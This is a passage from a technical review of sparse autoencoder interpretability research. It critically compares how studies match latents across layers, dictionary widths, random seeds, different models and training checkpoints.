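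The 50% to 80% figures also come from a different set of latents than the plotted ones. For this test, a latent counted as having disappeared if its necessity was below 0.4 for every latent at the next layer, meaning that each of those later latents fired mostly on tokens where the earlier one did not.

This rule excludes clean splits, where the necessity is 1 for every part, so splitting is unlikely to explain the latents in this test. Merging could still explain them. If three equally common latents that never fire together merge into one, each has a necessity of 0.33 for the merged latent.

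The rule also excludes many latents that fail the Pearson threshold. For example, if the counterpart fires on 90% of the old latent's tokens and nowhere else, the correlation is 0.949 but the necessity is 1. The old latent would count as having disappeared in the main results but would be excluded from this test. Very frequent latents are also excluded, because their necessity is high even for unrelated latents.

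A simple extension would be to project both the whole vector x′ and the reconstruction error onto d. If only the projection of x′ rose with the old latent's activation, the new SAE would be reconstructing the content with other latents. If neither projection rose, the model would have dropped or rotated the feature, and a probe could help tell which.

### What persistence can mean

A strong match between layers can also have several explanations. The model may carry the earlier latent's contribution forward unchanged. A later layer may compute the same feature again and add it to the residual stream. Or both latents may respond to the identity of the current token, which often remains readable throughout the model.

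Ablating the earlier latent can help show whether the model carries its contribution forward or a later layer recomputes the feature. If the model only carries the contribution forward, the later latent should stop firing. If a later layer recomputes the feature from other content, the later latent should still fire. If both happen, the later latent should weaken but remain active.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream entering an MLP and on that MLP's output, and found signs of recomputation. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present mainly in the incoming stream, those mainly in the output, and those in both. The last group suggests that MLPs often write features that are already in the incoming stream. For these shared latents, the directions in the two places were only weakly similar on average, so the MLP often wrote the feature along a new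 direction.

#### Token identity

The panic chain probably reflects token identity persisting across layers. Balcells and colleagues took activations from the input to each layer, so their layer-0 dictionary describes embeddings that no layer has processed, and its latents can depend only on the token and its position. Since the layer-0 panic latent correlates at 0.97 with its match at layer 1, the layer-1 latent must also be largely a word detector. The high correlations at later steps suggest the same for the rest of the chain.

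One could check whether the latents share anything beyond the word "panic" by correlating their activations only where it occurs. If both activate more strongly on the same uses, they share information about context. If the correlation falls to zero, the match reflects little more than the word itself.

Cho and colleagues studied such latents in a set of 3.9 million from six models. They counted a latent as single-token if one complete word clearly dominated its 20 strongest activations. To measure persistence, they compared the similarity of decoder directions across layers with that of random pairs of vectors. Between layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 small, the difference averaged 10.7 standard deviations for single-token latents and 4.0 for other latents.

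They also asked whether pairs of latents with high persistence scores have similar meanings. They converted the latents' written explanations into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and compared the vectors. In GPT-2 small, the average similarity was 0.682 for pairs with scores above 50 and 0.157 for pairs with scores below 5. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32.

This is good evidence that strong decoder matches tend to preserve meaning, but it compares only the strongest and weakest pairs. The weakest pairs barely match, so almost any useful measure would separate them from the strongest. The persistence scores are also hard to interpret on their own. If the reference distribution came from independent random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, even the maximum cosine of 1 would score only about 28, so scores above 50 must use a narrower reference distribution.

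Cho and colleagues inspected the most persistent pairs and found mostly single-token latents for names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", with examples from layers 5 and 6. Explanations that mention the same name are easy to recognise as similar, which may have raised the average. The inspection also seems to have used a looser definition of single-token latents, since only two latents at each of those layers meet the strict one. Still, the examples suggest that the most persistent latents largely represent specific tokens rather than more abstract features.

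#### Does the model use these latents?

Cho and colleagues then selected single-token latents whose decoder directions closely matched a token's embedding. They removed these latents wherever they fired and measured the change in the model's score for the corresponding token. As controls, they removed other latents from the same SAE with similar activation strength. Removing the single-token latents lowered the token's score significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers, counted across seven combinations of model and SAE.

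Removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding might lower that token's score regardless of the latent's role. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with controls whose directions were equally close to an embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

In Gemma 2 2B, removing latents in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing them in the first quarter. In Gemma 3 1B, it lowered the score only about three to four times as much. But early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption at later layers as late removals did, measured by reading out a token prediction from each of those layers. Later layers therefore depend on the early latents, which supports the view that the model carries at least some of this information forward.

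The effect of removal also depended on the SAE. With the *Gemma Scope* and BatchTopK dictionaries, removals at 92% to 100% of layers significantly changed the readout at some later layer. With a public set of dictionaries for Llama-based models, removals did so at only 31% to 34% of layers. With that set, 96% to 98% of the tokens also stayed close to their original rank in the readout at the layer of the removal, so other content probably carried the same information, and a persistent latent can be one of several copies of it.

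These experiments show that many single-token latents matter to the model. Since they measured token predictions and not the matched latents at later layers, they don't show that a particular latent persists because of its predecessor.

### One dictionary for several layers

Training one dictionary on several layers avoids the need to match latents afterwards. In Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE, a latent often fired at only one layer on a given token.

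One study measured how a latent's activity spreads across layers using the variance of the layer number, weighted by how strongly the latent fires at each layer. A latent that fires equally at layers 3 and 9 on the same token has a variance of 9 on that token. If it fires only at layer 3 on one token and equally strongly, but only at layer 9, on another, the variance is 0 for each token but 9 for the two together. Across eight models, the variance within single tokens was only about 1% to 10% of a latent's total variance. Most latents were therefore active at several layers, but on different tokens.

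Such a latent's activations at two layers would correlate weakly over the same tokens, even though its weights are identical at both. This agrees with the high turnover that Balcells and colleagues found, and it can't come from separate SAEs learning different latents. Rotation is a possible cause, but the tuned lens made activity on single tokens only modestly more spread out. Competition is another possible cause. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer, so new content can push a latent out even if the model still represents its feature.

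The crosscoder results of Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features persist across more layers. In an 18-layer model, most of the crosscoder's latents had decoder vectors that were largest at one layer and shrank on either side, often gradually. Many latents kept substantial decoder vectors across most layers. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder also had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, which have to learn a persistent feature again at each layer.

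The two results are easier to reconcile given that they use different definitions of "the same latent". A multi-layer SAE requires a latent to keep the same direction at every layer, as decoder matching does. A crosscoder requires a latent to have the same activation at every layer on a given token but lets its direction change, which is closer to activation matching. A feature whose direction rotates steadily across layers would therefore seem short-lived in a multi-layer SAE and long-lived in a crosscoder.

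A crosscoder's design also assumes some persistence. All layers share a latent's activation, so the latent can't be active at layer 3 and inactive at layer 4 on the same token. The latent's decoder vectors show which layers' activations it helps reconstruct on average, which is weaker evidence of persistence than finding the latent separately at each layer.

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested which layers crosscoder latents get their information from. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers, set each layer's input to zero in turn and measured the relative change in each latent's activation. For each latent, they divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest. This score ranges from 1, for a latent that depends on one layer, to 8, for a latent that depends equally on all eight. The average was about 2, although the same calculation with decoder lengths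 gave more than 7.

A latent that reads from two layers may still represent a feature that persists across many. If all eight layers contain the same information, the latent can get it from one, and the training loss doesn't reward reading more. Token identity may be an example. In a version that Demou and colleagues trained to draw on more layers, the latents that still relied on a single layer detected surface patterns such as digits and closing brackets, while those that drew on most layers detected concepts such as US states and cities.

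That version randomly hides layers during training, which penalises latents that depend on only one. It roughly doubled the average number of layers on which latents depended. Kaneko and colleagues also build continuity into training, by making each layer's latents predict the active latents at the next layer. They acknowledge that this may suppress latents that contribute little to the prediction. Both methods may make latents easier to follow through the model, but their training favours latents that persist, so they can't provide a neutral estimate of how many layers features last.

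## Matching across dictionary widths, training seeds and models

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model describe the same activation vectors. If a latent in one has no match in the other, the cause must be a difference in the SAEs' random starting weights, width, sparsity or training text, rather than anything the model did between layers. Matching at a fixed layer therefore tests whether latents reflect the model or just one training run. Researchers disagree about the answer, partly because they count different things.

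### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if the Hungarian algorithm gave it the same partner using encoder weights as using decoder weights, with both cosine similarities at 0.7 or more. By this definition, 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents.

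Training seven more SAEs increased the share of latents with a match, but with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in the other eight. The rarest latents were the most likely to be unmatched, but many unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted its firings well. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10.

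The share of matched latents fell when Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionaries or let more latents fire on each token, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that used ReLU with a sparsity penalty had a larger share of matched latents than TopK SAEs.

The seed may also affect comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every *Gemma Scope* SAE started from the same seed, and they suspect that the good matches Balagansky and colleagues found between layers depend on this. The suspicion is reasonable, because decoder directions in *Feature Lottery?* stayed close to their random starting point. If the *Gemma Scope* directions also moved little, two dictionaries could match well by decoder cosine mainly because they started in the same place. Repeating the layer comparison with independent seeds would show whether the matches depend on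 the shared seed.

A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient standard if "shared" is supposed to mean that two latents do the same thing. Li gives a formula for the squared difference between two latents' contributions at the SAE's layer, relative to the size of the first:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the uncentred activation similarity, and r is the ratio of the two latents' overall activation strengths. For a pair with c = 0.7 that is otherwise identical (ρ = 1 and r = 1), the difference is 0.6. Li's tolerance is 0.25, so cρ must be at least 0.875 when r is 1. Li tested whether this tolerance, applied at the SAE's layer in vision models, could predict if removing the two latents would have similar effects on the final output. The prediction was correct for at least 98.7% of matched pairs in every setting. A rule based on encoder and decoder cosines was correct for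 at least 96.6%.

### Dictionaries of different widths

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. The comparison tests whether the extra latents in a larger dictionary capture something the smaller one missed or only divide the same content more finely.

In SAE stitching, Leask and colleagues add a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. Suppose the activation vector contains 5d, where d has length 1, and the added latent contributes 5d. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction has no component along d, adding the latent lowers the squared error along d from 25 to 0. If the reconstruction already contains 5d, the total becomes 10d and the error rises from 0 to 25. Leask and colleagues call latents that lower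 the error novel latents and those that raise it reconstruction latents.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by decoder cosine. In GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its highest cosine with the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding novel latents from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768 tended to reduce the error. They then swapped the remaining latents, called reconstruction latents, for the similar latents in the smaller SAE. They repeated both steps to go from 768 latents to 12,288. Additions and swaps both reduced the error on average, which implies that the smaller dictionaries had missed some content altogether.

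Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape has six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with one latent per combination has nine, but a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity can favour the larger set even though it contains no new information.

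They also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that many latents could be broken down further. A latent for Einstein, for example, decomposed into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. They conclude that SAEs don't find a unique, complete and indivisible set of units, and recommend choosing the width that suits the task.

These results describe what larger dictionaries add and combine, but not how many of a small dictionary's latents are still present in all the larger ones.

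### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries can vary in all these ways even if a model has one fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. They assume that the model's vector for a text x is a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where a_i is the direction of atom i and z_i(x) its strength, which is never negative. At most K of the M atoms are active in any text, and their directions are distinct enough that the strengths can be worked out from the vector.

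Peng and colleagues prove that if atoms also occur in every combination, with freely varying strengths, any other exact dictionary of this kind must sometimes use at least K active latents. If it has fewer than M latents, it must sometimes use at least 2K.

The nine colour-shape latents seem to break this rule, since they need only one active latent instead of two. This works because each shape in the example has only one colour, and a "blue square" latent always writes blue and square in the same ratio. That latent could not reproduce an activation vector that was strongly blue and faintly square. The disagreement with Leask and colleagues therefore depends partly on how freely features combine in real activations.

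Trained dictionaries are usually smaller than M and only approximate. The recovery principle covers this case. Let p_i be the share of texts in which atom i is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common, and let

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

be the combined frequency of all atoms after the first m. If a dictionary of m latents uses the right sparsity and comes close to the lowest possible loss, it recovers every atom for which

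$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where C doesn't depend on m or M. Recovering an atom means having a latent that writes nearly the same direction and one that fires on nearly the same texts. T(m) falls as the dictionary grows, so wider dictionaries should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If frequencies fall as 1/i², T(m) is about 1/m, and the condition holds for atoms up to roughly √(m/C). With C = 1, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. A lower match rate in wider dictionaries, as in the seed experiments, is therefore compatible with the principle. The theorem does not imply a specific match rate, and in simulations the SAEs recovered far more atoms than it guarantees.

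### Persistence from 4,096 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used dictionaries of nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. They compared each larger dictionary separately, using maximum matching at a threshold of 0.7. The table shows the results for the dictionaries of 4,096 latents.

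| Model | Persistent by decoder cosine | Persistent by activation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72.6% | 59.7% |
| Nemotron | 69.4% | 66.4% |

Chance can't explain the decoder matches, because the closest of 131,072 random directions in Gemini's 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given latent. Latents that fire on more texts were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts. Wider dictionaries had about as many broad latents as narrower ones, plus many more rare ones. This is good evidence that widening a dictionary does not simply split all of its latents into smaller pieces.

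The persistence of 72.6% of Gemini latents contradicts the seed results less than the percentages suggest, because those latents number 2,974, or 2.3% of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose compared entire dictionaries of equal width, including all their rare latents, and required the encoders to agree as well. A core of common latents could recur in almost every dictionary even if most of a large dictionary depends on the seed.

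### Parent latents that vanish and return

A version of the recovery principle also covers hierarchies, in which a general parent atom is active whenever one of its more specific children is. It predicts that a large enough dictionary will have latents that fire like the parent and others that fire like each child. This seems to conflict with splitting and absorption, where general latents lose some or all of their firings as dictionaries grow.

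Peng and colleagues explain the difference using a parent atom for pets and child atoms for dogs and cats. A dictionary with room for only one latent learns a mixture that fires for every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for all pets. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. This last arrangement needs two active latents per animal instead of one, so it also requires a looser sparsity limit.

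They found this pattern in the Gemini dictionaries for inputs that begin with "a". For the latent that best detects the letter at each of three widths, the table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix that the latent detects.

| Width | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

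At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of those inputs instead of the general latent. Each one's direction mixes the direction for "a" with the direction for its own prefix. The general latent still points mostly along the "a" latent from the largest dictionary, with a weight of 0.92, so it would probably count as a match by decoder cosine while missing most of the inputs it should detect. Cases like this may help explain why fewer Gemini latents persisted by activation than by direction.

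The limit on active latents also rose with width. It was 32 up to a width of 4,096, then 64, and finally 128 at the two largest widths. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the parent no longer vanished. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too strict a sparsity limit. This weakens the original evidence that parents return because dictionaries become wide enough. The persistence results don't have this problem, since Peng and colleagues reproduced them with 128 active latents at every width.

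Sparsity doesn't obviously explain the seed results. If too few active latents were the main cause, allowing more should make seeds agree better, but Paulo and Belrose found that it made them agree less in Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 small, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that raising the limit from 32 to 80 active latents reduced the share of latents found in nearly every dictionary from 62% to 50%. These limits may already have been too loose, since the theory requires the right number of active latents, not just a large one. Without an independent way to find that number, the sparsity explanation is hard to test.

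#### Which latents are the basic ones?

Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest dictionary as approximate atoms and describe smaller dictionaries as mixtures of them. For example, one latent in the 4,096-wide Gemini dictionary fires on the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers, while the largest dictionary has separate latents for these. Conversely, Leask and colleagues break latents from large dictionaries into parts that resemble latents from small ones.

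One can often write overlapping directions as combinations of each other, so a successful decomposition doesn't by itself show which set is more basic. The transformer example has better support because its parts also fire separately. A question about Autobots activates the franchise latent but not the one for "transform". A similar check for "Einstein" would test whether the parts fire on their own in other contexts and together account for the latent's activation.

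### Unstable latents in reproducible subspaces

A latent that never recurs in other dictionaries may still represent content that they all contain. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such cases in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each. They trained all of them on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, changing only the starting weights. For each latent, they computed the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

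The average was about 75%, but relatively few latents were near it. About 52% were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The researchers compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents. Because stable latents fired more often (on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones), they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

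To see how latents can fail to match while covering the same content, suppose one SAE learns three perpendicular directions:

$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1)$$

Another learns a rotated set:

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2)$$

The highest cosine between the two sets is 0.67, so no latent has a match at the 0.7 threshold, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

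Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable latents accounted for another dictionary's unstable latents almost as well as the second dictionary's own main directions did. A classifier trained on one dictionary to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions worked nearly as well on other dictionaries.

They then tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. Sharing a plane was therefore enough to make latents unstable, even without noise in the data.

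The evidence from GPT-2 is less conclusive because the shared region is large. Measured by effective rank, unstable latents occupy 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Part of this gap would arise by chance, because there are about five times as many stable latents and a larger set of directions fills a space more evenly. A fixed subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of a random direction's squared length. SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as GPT-2's activations would be a good baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may also make latents unstable.

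The result suggests that the two sides of the dispute may be describing different parts of the same dictionary. The recovery principle assumes that the activation vector determines the atoms' strengths. It generally doesn't when 20 features share a plane, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Atoms that meet the assumption could recur reliably, while features in crowded regions could be divided up differently each time.

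#### Embedding models and language models

Latents for text embeddings can mainly represent topics and other properties of a whole text. A language model's residual stream has a vector for every token, so its latents must also represent word fragments, punctuation and whatever helps predict the next token.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the most instability in those low-level patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the written explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. If embeddings contain fewer such patterns, SAEs trained on them should agree more often. The 70% persistence rate may therefore be too high for language models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

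### How training data affects agreement

Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on five collections of text: their full set of datasets, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the remaining datasets, and two groups made by splitting the full set at random. Depending on the pair, 22% to 61% of latents matched by activation, about the same range as by decoder direction. Latents that were common in both collections were more likely to have a matching direction. A latent may therefore be missing from a dictionary only because its concept was rare in the training text.

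The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They matched SAEs trained on fewer activation vectors to an SAE trained on 500 million, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights.

| Training vectors | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
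|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

For the SAE trained on 5 million vectors, the encoder and decoder gave the same partner for two-thirds of latents, but hardly any of those partners were close matches. This SAE still preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million vectors. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's individual latents are reproducible.

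The agreement on partners may be partly an artefact of shared starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs from another SAE type, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). Numbering is arbitrary, so this would be extremely unlikely unless the dictionaries had started from the same random weights. Latent 2782 fires on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions in one dictionary and on mathematical formatting and code in the other, and the average of its encoder and decoder cosines is below 0.2. The encoder and decoder probably agree on this pair because both still retain traces of the shared starting weights. If the BatchTopK SAEs also shared their starting weights, 66.6% overstates the real correspondence, and the 2.2% is even more striking.

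Some of the improvement with more data may come from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues say they used each vector once, in batches of 2,048. That would give about 2,400 updates for 5 million vectors and 244,000 for 500 million, but they also describe the number of updates as fixed.

More training doesn't seem to remove instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. The type of SAE made a larger difference. A ReLU SAE of similar sparsity had only 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Seed agreement is therefore not enough to judge quality, because a reproducible dictionary can still explain less of the variance in the model's activations.

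### Matching between different models

Separately trained models have different vector spaces, so researchers match latents between them by comparing activations. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M has 768, so the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors isn't even defined.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues compared the geometry of two models' dictionaries. They first paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents shared a partner. About 10% to 30% of the pairs remained.

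They arranged the remaining decoder directions in two tables, with matched latents in the same row, and compared the tables using singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA reduces each table to its main directions of variation, finds the weighted combinations of columns that correlate most highly between the tables, and averages those correlations. Rotating either model's space doesn't change the result.

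The score was 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same kinds of latents at random. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents within each model, gave only 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. Matched latents therefore have related but far from identical arrangements in the two models.

This result describes a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues removed punctuation pairs because they greatly reduced the scores, and the keyword filter kept pairs whose latents already matched on tokens. The samples of 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models and 30,000 for Pythia were too small to match rare latents reliably. Lan and colleagues also compared only models with the same tokenizer.

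Peng and colleagues didn't need to align tokens, because their embedding models give one vector per text. The largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries had about 11,000 matches with a correlation of at least 0.7 (8% of each dictionary) and about 27,000 with a correlation of at least 0.5 (21%). Some matches were for quite specific subjects, such as mechanical bearings and species of milkvetch.

#### Separate dictionaries and a shared one

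*SharedSAE* extends the comparison to four language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each and different tokenizers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9", the alignment procedure extends the shorter span until both cover the same text. It then takes each model's activation at the last token in that span.

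The researchers first trained a separate SAE for each model and matched the latents afterwards by activation. The median correlation between a latent and its best partner in another model was 0.43. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds had a median of 0.77. The second figure is the more useful upper reference because it shows how well the procedure works when the model is the same. It comes from a single pair of SAEs, but the large gap suggests that seed differences alone don't explain the weak matches between models.

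They then trained one dictionary for all four models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. When active latents were selected separately for each model, the median correlation between models was 0.785. The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance that the separate SAEs explained. Models can therefore have more in common than weak matches between separately trained dictionaries suggest.

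The 0.785 reflects the training objective as well as that common content, because training rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing one model's activations from another's latents. In an earlier version with a different selection rule, removing this reward reduced the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The models also use the shared latents somewhat differently: scores for how strongly a latent promotes particular outputs had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. A description of when a latent fires therefore transfers more reliably than a prediction of what steering with it will do.

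## Following latents across training checkpoints

Latents should be easier to match between two checkpoints of one language model than between unrelated models, because the checkpoints share an architecture and a tokenizer, and training turned the earlier weights into the later ones. Researchers can train an SAE at each checkpoint, match latents between successive checkpoints and join the matches into chains called lineages. These are meant to show when a latent first appears and how long it lasts.

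### Building lineages from separate SAEs

Stecher and colleagues built lineages for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M across seven checkpoints, which were the random starting weights (step 0) and steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 (the end of training). At each checkpoint, they trained a separate TopK SAE on each of four layers. They recorded the latents' activations on the same 20,000 tokens at every checkpoint, matched the latents by Hungarian assignment on the Pearson correlations, and kept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

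A latent has survived if it has a match at the next checkpoint and died if it doesn't. A latent is newly born if it fires often enough to count but has no match at the previous checkpoint.

Suppose a latent at step 1,000 matches one at step 10,000 with a correlation of 0.8, and that one matches a latent at step 40,000 with a correlation of 0.6. The best remaining partner at step 80,000 has a correlation of only 0.45, too low for a match, so the lineage ends at step 40,000. A single failed match ends a lineage, however good the earlier matches were. The latents at steps 1,000 and 40,000 could also be uncorrelated, because correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 are too low to rule that out. The same can happen on long paths through a flow graph.

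Stecher and colleagues called a lineage long-lived if it was present at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 long-lived latents in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of those in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M were already present. Pythia-160M still predicted text poorly at that point, with a loss above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. They concluded that the model largely settles on a lasting core of features in the first 1% of training.

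The definition makes some of this unavoidable, because a latent that first appears after step 40,000 can't be present at four checkpoints. The researchers also tried stricter definitions for Pythia-160M:

| Checkpoints required | Long-lived latents | Present by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 6 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
| At least 5 of 6 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| All 6 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

The table adds no evidence that the core forms early, although they took its rising percentages as support for early commitment. The same 37 latents make up the last column every time, and a latent present at all six checkpoints must be present at the first.

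Another result is hard to reconcile with these counts. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents in the broadest-firing quarter at step 1,000 reportedly survived to the end, compared with 0.6% in the narrowest quarter. Across the four layers, 3,198 latents fired often enough to count, so 43% of a quarter would be about 340, far more than 37. The long-lived latents may have had to meet further criteria, since an appendix also describes their firings as including those of many other latents.

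### Firing patterns settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues compared each long-lived latent's firing pattern and decoder direction during training with those at the end. At step 1,000, the firing patterns already correlated highly with the final ones, but the decoder directions were nearly unrelated to their final values and approached them only gradually over the rest of training.

If this is the usual order, decoder matching will be badly misleading early in training. Suppose a latent fires on the same tokens at steps 1,000 and 10,000, but its direction turns by 80 degrees in between. Its activation correlation could be close to 1, yet decoder matching would count this as one death and one birth. As with rotation across layers, comparing closer checkpoints would help if the direction turned steadily.

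The comparison favours firing patterns, however, because the researchers built the lineages from activation correlations. This prevented a latent from becoming long-lived if its firing pattern changed too much, even though its direction was free to change. A fairer test would also build lineages from decoder cosines and check whether the firing patterns in those lineages had settled.

Other methods also show that latents' directions change during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models. In Pythia-160M, most latents' directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterwards. The directions then rotated more slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those from soon after step 1,000. This suggests a sharper turn than the gradual change that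 Stecher and colleagues describe, although their checkpoint at step 1,000 may fall in the middle of that turn. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that latents' directions in Pythia-410M kept drifting even after the text that activates them had stabilized.

One possible cause of the early turn is a change in the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final vectors into scores for each possible next token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) found that this matrix reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training (roughly steps 512 to 1,600). A latent that promotes certain tokens might have to turn when those tokens' directions change. The timing fits, but the link to latents in middle layers is conjecture.

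*Feature Lottery?* found the opposite order, but within the training of a single SAE, whose latents kept much of their random starting direction. Stecher and colleagues used independent SAEs, which had no shared starting point.

#### Putting old directions back

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the later changes in direction matter by replacing the decoder directions of the long-lived latents in the final SAEs with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the latents did (0.90 and 0.52). Using the encoder rows from step 1,000 instead raised it by 0.58 and 0.44.

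Using a latent's old direction can easily be worse than removing the latent. Suppose a latent contributes 5d and its old direction is e, where d and e are perpendicular unit vectors. Removing the latent leaves a squared error of 25, while replacing 5d with 5e leaves that error and adds another 25 along e. The test confirms that the directions changed in a way that matters to the final model, but not that the latents became important because their directions changed.

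### Births and deaths caused by the SAE

Separately trained SAEs can produce births and deaths even if the model doesn't change. Suppose each latent had a 70% chance of finding a match in an SAE trained on the same activations from a different seed. If the chances were independent, only 17% of latents would survive the five comparisons between step 1,000 and step 143,000. In practice, some latents recur in almost every dictionary and others in almost none, so long-lived latents may simply be those that SAEs recover reliably. For this reason, He and colleagues consider it error-prone to match separate SAEs across training checkpoints.

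Short training makes the problem worse. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on 256,000 activation vectors (4,000 steps with batches of 64), about a twentieth of the amount that Ghosh and colleagues found far too small for reproducible latents in Gemma 2 2B. Restricting the analysis to latents that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens should help, since common latents are more reproducible.

As their main control, the researchers repeated the analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M. The number of long-lived latents varied by at most 12%, and in every repeat at least 70% of them had been broad-firing at birth. The results also held with a larger training budget for the SAEs. These checks show that the group's size and general character are stable, but not that it contains the same latents each time.

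As with layers, a more direct control would be to match two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds, since any latent that appeared to die between them would be a false death.

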